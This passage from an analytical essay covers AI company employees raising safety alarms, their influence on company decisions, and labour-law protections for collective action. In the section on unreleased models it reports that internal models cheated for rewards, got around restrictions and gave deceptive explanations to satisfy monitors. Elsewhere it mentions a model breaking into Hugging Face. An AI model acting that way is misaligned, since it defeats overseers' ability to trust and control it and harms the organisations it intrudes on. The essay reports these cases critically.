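Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. He said they cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, the Associated Press journalist Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Coxon also wrote that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers expressed fear in private but softened their language for the press. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes that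 passage. The posts drew more than 100 million views.

Coxon's complaint resembled the engineer's in version B, where nobody has broken a rule. He was challenging the companies' whole strategy, which Anthropic's published reporting channel doesn't cover.

Many colleagues agreed with Coxon. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, according to a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times. Another wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public" and called this a good thing. The New York Times spoke to a dozen employees across Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Six people said that some workers were now urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed.

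Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon publicly without resigning. He put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. According to Fortune (2026), another Anthropic researcher wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and blamed commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors for the companies' decision to keep building. If that is right, many senior staff already shared the junior staff's fear, but junior staff had no way to make them act on it.

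Coxon's timing probably helped him. Another Anthropic researcher had announced in February that he was leaving, partly to write poetry, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). By September the public had learned that AI models could break into real companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares. Members of Congress from both parties responded within days. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session.

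### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Two days after Coxon resigned, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. The New York Times named nobody else behind it and gave no membership figure, so it is unclear how many current employees belong or how many of them are junior.

The Coalition wants "stronger safeguards" and aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin encouraged people staying in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage. Workers acting together could demand the right to report safety concerns or stop a release, but the Coalition's stated aims include neither.

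Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a blog post based partly on conversations with organisers, suggests what such a group might demand, including a deadline for bringing in independent evaluators, more openness about how much computing power goes to safety, and stronger protection against unfair dismissal. Staff might also jointly refuse to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, which would work much like a veto if enough of the people who could build it took part. The Coalition hasn't necessarily adopted these ideas.

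### The warning about unreleased models

On 24 November, Axios published "Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release", based on more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions inside the companies. The sources worried that reinforcement learning teaches capable models to cheat for rewards and get around restrictions. Some of the most advanced internal models also gave deceptive explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them, according to Daily Sabah's "Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models".

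Some sources thought the companies could solve these problems, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* describes the report as showing a split between rank-and-file researchers and executives over how fast to go. But the researchers also disagreed among themselves, so executives had no single staff demand to accept or reject.

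Neither company accepted the call to stop training. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*, Anthropic's spokesperson argued that an unreleased model isn't necessarily safe, and said Anthropic might delay or withhold models despite the cost. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen its security.

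Anthropic's point about internal models is fair, since the model that broke into Hugging Face was being tested at the time. But it also strengthens the case for stopping training, because it means withholding a release may not be enough.

Talking to a reporter was riskier for these sources than calling a regulator, because neither California law nor OpenAI's policy for its American staff protects disclosures to the press. According to Astral Codex Ten, companies sometimes check how often each employee opened a leaked document, because someone agonising over a leak tends to reread it. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees. OpenAI employees would be safer speaking through Congress, which the company's policy allows.

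### What the companies did next

Several company decisions followed soon after staff spoke up, but most have other plausible explanations:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What staff had done | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | OpenAI publicly distanced itself from Leading the Future, a political group its president funds | Raised the issue at a tense meeting in May | No other cause as specific |
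| 28–29 July | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the pacing letter | Gathered more than 1,000 signatures | Anthropic already held this view, and OpenAI had helped with the wording |
| July and August | OpenAI paused some training and delayed Astra | Voiced concern internally and signed the letter | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results |
| 12 September | Anthropic promised outside evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI said it would follow | Backed Coxon and urged executives to pause | The summer's security incidents and pressure from Congress |
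| By 16 September | OpenAI said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 | The same | OpenAI's continuing safety work |
| 29 September | Six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety | No specific request for it | President Trump hosted the signing and published the accord |
| By 30 September | OpenAI's president dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future | Criticised the group and funded a rival | He called the matter a distraction |

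Staff can most plausibly take credit for the decisions on political money. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections). Employees pressed OpenAI's global affairs chief to clarify the company's links to the group, and the public statement came shortly afterwards, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that by July seven current employees had together given more than $215,000 to a rival group that supports stricter AI safety rules.

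Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that by the end of September, Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million, because the matter had become "so much of a distraction". Drawing on internal messages, Lovely (2026) credits employees with his decision in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*. Brockman's explanation is compatible with this, since staff had caused much of the distraction.

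Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to support regulation, including a late endorsement of California's bill on independent audits. OpenAI told Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, that its policy was driven by the growing abilities of its technology. Executives also expected some regulation anyway and wanted to shape it. But a source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" the company. The source had no obvious reason to flatter the researchers, so the complaint is decent evidence that they had some influence on policy.

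The promise about outside evaluators is harder to judge. Amodei made it in a 3,800-word essay four days after Coxon resigned. Evaluators would get offices, badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Coxon and his colleagues probably affected the timing, but the summer's break-ins had already given Anthropic a strong reason to let outsiders check its work. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers less than three weeks after making a matching promise. Two of them said the company had objected to their contact with outside safety groups.

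Staff deserve less credit for the August pause. Altman was already saying in late July that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training. A source told Axios that the incident had begun a broader change in how AI companies thought about safety (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Researchers' alarm may have been one of the reasons executives took the incident so seriously, but outsiders can't separate its effect from that of the incident itself.

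The White House accord's four voluntary commitments cover internal monitoring, a team to oversee it, outside assessment and a board committee to receive the results, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. None of them gives employees a right to report a concern or stop work.

No company is known to have cancelled a release because junior staff objected. OpenAI still planned to release Astra broadly, initially limiting its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

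### Who can afford to use this leverage

Companies listen to researchers they can't easily replace. Curi reports that competition for the best of them has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told her that CEOs had to prioritise safety to keep such people. A junior evaluator with two years' experience can make the same argument about a model as a top researcher, but the company would lose much less if the evaluator left. Coxon's case shows that a little-known researcher can attract enormous public attention, but junior staff can't rely on that happening.

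Savings matter too. The seven employees who funded the rival political group gave an average of more than $30,000 each, which many junior staff couldn't spare. Staff with unvested equity or an employer-sponsored visa also have more to lose by resigning and may stay quiet even if they are as worried as Coxon was.

People who resign also lose access to evidence. Coxon can no longer examine an unreleased model or comment on Anthropic's draft Risk Reports. By November, Axios's sources could describe recent behaviour inside the companies that he could not have seen directly. David Robinson, a leader on OpenAI's safety team until he resigned, told KSL for *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* that the White House accord was "no substitute for hard law". Former staff can make that kind of argument for years, but their knowledge of the models goes out of date within months.

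Hubinger spoke out and stayed, which kept his access, but staff can do this only while their employer tolerates it. Researchers may also lose their leverage. Astral Codex Ten warns that AI could start to make them obsolete as early as 2027, and urges them to organise before then.

### What US labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees when two or more of them act together over their working conditions, even if they have no union. According to Astral Codex Ten, a company may not fire them for belonging to a group, planning demands with colleagues or striking over workplace conditions. The Act excludes independent contractors, including contract red-teamers. It also excludes supervisors, so an engineer who manages nobody has a protection that the engineer's boss may lack.

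The main limit is that staff who strike are protected from dismissal only if the dispute is about a workplace issue. According to Astral Codex Ten, whistleblower protections, audits and the size of the safety team can all count as workplace issues. So can AI that improves itself, because it would automate the researchers' own jobs. An employer would probably contest some of these. The danger to humanity in general doesn't count, so staff can still strike over it, but the company may dismiss them.

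Even a protected strike is risky, because a company can hire replacements and keep them after the strike ends. According to Astral Codex Ten, top researchers' scarcity would protect them better than the law does, because dismissing dozens of them would be a public-relations disaster. That may be true of dozens, but OpenAI dismissed three despite the bad publicity.

The blog also suggests that staff at rival companies could coordinate. If OpenAI's researchers refused to build a model that was hard to monitor, Anthropic's could promise to strike if their own company built one. This would weaken the usual excuse that a competitor will build it first, although Meta or a Chinese developer still might. The blogger admits that such a deal could be legally borderline. Companies face a similar legal problem, and a lawsuit already accuses four of them of illegally agreeing to slow their products' improvement.

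The wording of the evaluations engineer's demand could therefore decide whether it is protected. If the engineer and a colleague ask for a rule that managers must consult the people who run a safety test before shortening it, they are arguably talking about their own working conditions. They probably aren't if they demand that the company cancel a release because the model endangers the public.
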